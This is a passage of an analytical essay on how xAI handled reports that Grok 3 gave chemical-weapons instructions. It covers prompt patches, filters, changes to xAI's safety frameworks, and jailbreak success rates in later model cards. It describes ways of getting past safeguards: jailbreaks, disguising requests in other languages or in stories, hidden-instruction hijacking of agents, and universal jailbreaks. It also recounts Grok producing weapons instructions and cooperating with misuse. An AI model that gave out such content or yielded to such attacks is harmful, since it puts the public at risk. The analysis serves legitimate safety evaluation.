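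According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then sort the individual news articles in the same way. If the articles about an event get different labels, the event gets the most common one.

All eight articles in this entry are labelled "incident", but only four are about chemical weapons. Three are about the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and one is about people uploading medical records to Grok. In the explanation for the whole entry, "realized harm" refers to the censorship. The weapons come up in the explanations for individual articles. According to one of these, the harm was realised because Grok had generated the weapons instructions and a developer had shown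 them publicly.

None of the eight summaries describes an attack or anyone hurt by a chemical weapon. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger, so instructions that nobody is known to have used are better described as a hazard. The four weapons articles, all in French and published between 28 February and 4 March, are not four separate findings. One headline repeats Ekenstam's claim about hundreds of pages and a supplier list.

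The AI Incident Database's *Grok 3* page lists one incident, which involved threats and hate speech against a Minnesota lawyer in July 2025.

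## xAI's patches, statements and policy documents

Linus Ekenstam's account is the only public evidence that xAI patched Grok 3's chemical-weapons answers. He called the company "very responsive", although he could still get around some of the new guardrails. xAI does not appear to have published anything about Adversa AI's report or about the patch, including what it changed and whether the company tested it afterwards.

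### What a developer can change within days

The quickest repair is an extra line in the system prompt, and xAI added one between 20 and 21 February. Users had asked Grok which living American most deserved the death penalty, and it named Donald Trump. It named Musk when the question was slightly different. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, publicly called this a terrible failure. In the new line, xAI instructed Grok that if anyone asked who deserved the death penalty or deserved to die, it should reply that an AI is not allowed to make that choice.

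The line probably dealt with the viral question, but it covers only one topic in one or two wordings. A user could instead ask Grok to rank politicians by the sentence a very harsh judge would give them, and Grok would have to infer that the instruction applied. In the library example, telling the chatbot never to write book-club quizzes doesn't stop it from writing crosswords. A patch to block questions about chemical weapons has the same problem on a larger scale, because people can ask in another language, inside a story or over twenty messages.

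xAI found that putting its whole refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt, with a warning about jailbreaks, greatly reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered, because the model reasoned through the policy before replying. So the February line was weak more because it covered so little than because it was only a line in a prompt.

Filters are also quick to add. An input filter checks the user's request and may miss a subject the user has disguised, while an output filter checks the reply, which must contain the dangerous content in some form to be useful to the user.

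Almost all the messages a filter checks are harmless, so even a low error rate can block far more harmless messages than dangerous ones. Suppose users send ten million messages a day, and 100 of them seek help with a chemical weapon. A filter that catches 97% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block 97 dangerous messages and about 100,000 harmless ones. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep filters narrow, and xAI described the ones it built for Grok 4 as "narrow, topically-focused". A filter for chemical weapons would not stop the answers about firearms that users also posted in February.

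Further training is slower, since the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and test it again, but it can cover more wordings. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes this process for a later model. xAI first trained the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests to make it better at telling them apart. It also had the model apply various attacks to the training data, so that the same request appeared in many disguised forms. When xAI launched Grok 3, it said it was interested in this kind of work, which it called "adversarial robustness during training".

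Ekenstam's account best fits a filter or a prompt line, because the fix came quickly and left gaps. But xAI was still training Grok 3 and updating it often, so the company could also have swapped in a newer version of the model.

### Who could change the system prompt

Staff can damage a prompt as easily as they can repair it, since either edit takes minutes. In the same week, users found the instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

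If that is right, one employee could change what Grok told every user without a second person checking. Culture is a poor explanation for this, because the same lack of review would have let an employee delete a line about weapons by mistake. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could read them, which makes it odd that Grok had refused Adversa AI's plain request for the prompt a few days earlier.

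The problem came back in May 2025, when Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process. It promised tighter checks and began publishing its prompts.

### The clause added on 20 February

Three days after the launch, xAI posted a second version of its draft framework, still labelled the "first draft iteration". It is almost identical to the version of 10 February but adds an exception. Under the original draft, only vetted users such as safety auditors could get answers to high-risk requests. The second version would also let Grok answer if the information was "readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

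xAI's own examples of high-risk requests include one for step-by-step instructions for mass violence. Taken literally, the clause would let Grok give any user such instructions as long as the user could easily have found them online.

xAI may have had something more sensible in mind. A student who asks how nerve agents affect the body can read the answer in an encyclopedia, and a refusal would annoy the student without protecting anyone. But the clause does not separate that question from a request for a plan, and it leaves open whether the test applies to each fact or to the whole answer.

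Suppose that a plan needs ten facts, all of them online, and that a beginner picks the correct version of each one 80% of the time. The beginner gets all ten right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the correct plan is not readily available even though every fact in it is. xAI later acknowledged this danger in its August 2025 framework, warning that AI models could "help automate knowledge compilation" for people trying to build weapons, but it kept the exception in the same document (xAI, 2025).

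xAI gave no reason for adding the clause. The date looks suspicious, since Adversa AI had published its report two days earlier, but the change came before Ekenstam's best-known posts. It would also have been a poor excuse for Grok 3's answers, because both drafts covered only future models "not currently in development".

### From the draft to the framework of August 2025

xAI had promised an updated framework within three months. It published one on 20 August 2025, about three months late. In the meantime it released Grok 4, without a model card.

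Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, but Nolan also reported that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Even with the results, this would have answered only half of the complaint, because such tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed and cannot show whether the safeguards work.

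The February draft would not have helped the critics much, because it probably didn't apply to Grok 4 either. xAI (2025) dated the start of training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 to about September 2024 in a list attached to its December 2025 framework, so both were in development when xAI wrote the draft. The first listed model to begin training later was Grok 4.1, which xAI released after the August framework had replaced the draft. If the dates are right, the draft never applied to any of the listed models.

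The August framework added a numerical limit on harmful answers. xAI would accept the risk of deploying a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The limit applied to the answers a model gave users, not to its underlying knowledge. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 87% on WMDP-Bio, above the draft's example limits of 15% and 65%.

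A limit of 1 in 20 is still fairly loose. If each restricted question has an independent 4% chance of being answered, someone who asks 20 of them has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also did not specify whether the limit applies when the user tries a jailbreak, as the February testers did.

xAI also described more precisely what its filters should block. With outside specialists, it had identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, including planning, getting around controls on supplies, and acquiring materials. The supplier list that Ekenstam said he had received would fall squarely within these.

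xAI weakened other promises. The August version dropped the draft's statement that safeguards are "adequate only if" the model stays within the thresholds, along with the promise that internal and external red teams would attack the safeguards. In February, xAI wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but it changed "would" to "may" in August.

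xAI soon broke even the new policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation. California had just passed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, so a similar breach could later have become a legal problem.

### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

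xAI wrote the December framework to comply with that law. It kept the exception and the limit of 1 in 20, and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The earlier versions had focused on more than 100 deaths.

The framework of 30 June 2026 differs much more. xAI (2026) dropped the exception for easily available information and cited requests for help making common chemical warfare agents as an example of what triggers heightened safeguards. On paper, these changes are the clearest response to the kind of answer users had reported 16 months earlier. xAI also required an acceptable level of risk before public release, but removed the numbers that would let an outsider check whether a model meets that requirement.

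| Version | Easily available information exempt? | Stated limit on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | No | None |
| Draft, 20 February 2025 | Yes | None |
| 20 August 2025 | Yes | Under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| 30 December 2025 | Yes | Under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| 30 June 2026 | No | None |

xAI has not explained why the numbers are missing. It might have left them out because a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

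### The model cards

xAI does not appear to have ever published a model card for Grok 3, and its cards for later models give no refusal or jailbreak figures for Grok 3. xAI came closest to an official verdict in the Grok 4 card of 20 August 2025, where it admitted that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It did not name Grok 3, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before Grok 4. The admission supports the February testers' general finding but does not confirm any particular answer they reported.

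Later cards came out faster. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted that it had no card yet. xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, dated the card 14 July. The August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 no longer covers the latest model, since Deutscher reported the release of Grok 4.7 in September.

| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | Harmful requests answered with a jailbreak |
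|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 5% to 7% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% to 3.9%, depending on the test |

xAI chose its own requests and attacks, so its far better figures can't safely be compared with those from Holistic AI's audit of Grok 3, where 36 of 37 jailbreaks worked. In July 2025 Holistic AI found that 90% of its jailbreaks worked on Grok 4, and a month later xAI reported a rate of 1% or less. Different prompts could explain part of that gap. xAI also tested the version customers were using in August, after it had added safeguards, so both results could be correct.

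The figures are hard to compare even with each other. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the earlier results covered only English prompts because of a settings error, although xAI had described a test in six languages. The apparent rise from 0% to between 5% and 7% may therefore come from the added languages. xAI also changed the requests, using ones for Grok 4 that showed a clear intent to commit a crime, which are the easiest to recognise. For Grok 4.5, it included some whose intent was "well-hidden", so 1.1% on that test could be a better result than 0% on the old one.

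Strangely, Grok 4.1 answered 2% of requests with a jailbreak and 7% without one. The model may have detected familiar jailbreaks and refused more often. Or the figures may measure different things, since xAI said it checked whether jailbreaks got the model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. In that case, the 2% would be in addition to the 7%.

xAI also tested Grok 4.1's input filter separately. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and almost no chemistry requests when users asked directly. When the requests included an attack on the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. A request that slips past the filter still has to get past the model's training. If the filter missed 20% of attacks, the model answered 2%, and the two failed independently, only 1 attack in 250 would succeed. An attacker, though, looks for wording that beats both, and xAI did not publish a combined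 figure for these requests.

Grok 4.20's card has the most informative comparison, because xAI ran an automated audit alongside its usual test of single-message requests. In the audit, a program built detailed scenarios and pressured the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 33% for Grok 4.1. The same models answered between 0% and 7% of the single-message requests. xAI's own results therefore suggest that its headline figures understate what a persistent user can get.

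The card also shows that, in a test of hijacking AI agents through hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20, up from 2% for Grok 4. Alex Polyakov had warned about this danger in February 2025. xAI did not explain the rise. It had given outside evaluators an early version of the model for red-teaming, much as the February draft had promised, but the card does not include their findings.

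An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack. If seven of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a test always work and the rest always fail, the average is 0.7%, but anyone who has one of the seven can get an answer to every request. FAR.AI's researchers looked for such widely effective jailbreaks that same month and found dozens for Grok 4.5.

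xAI reported mixed progress for Grok 4.6. The compliance rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's own collection of jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. It was 1.0% on attacks spread over longer conversations, with no earlier figure for comparison. The model refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry tests, where Grok 4.5 had refused about 97%.

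xAI also wrote that Grok 4.6's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds in its June framework. That framework has no numerical thresholds. Without safeguards, the model scored 90.0% on WMDP-Bio, so if xAI has a limit for that test, it must be above 90%.
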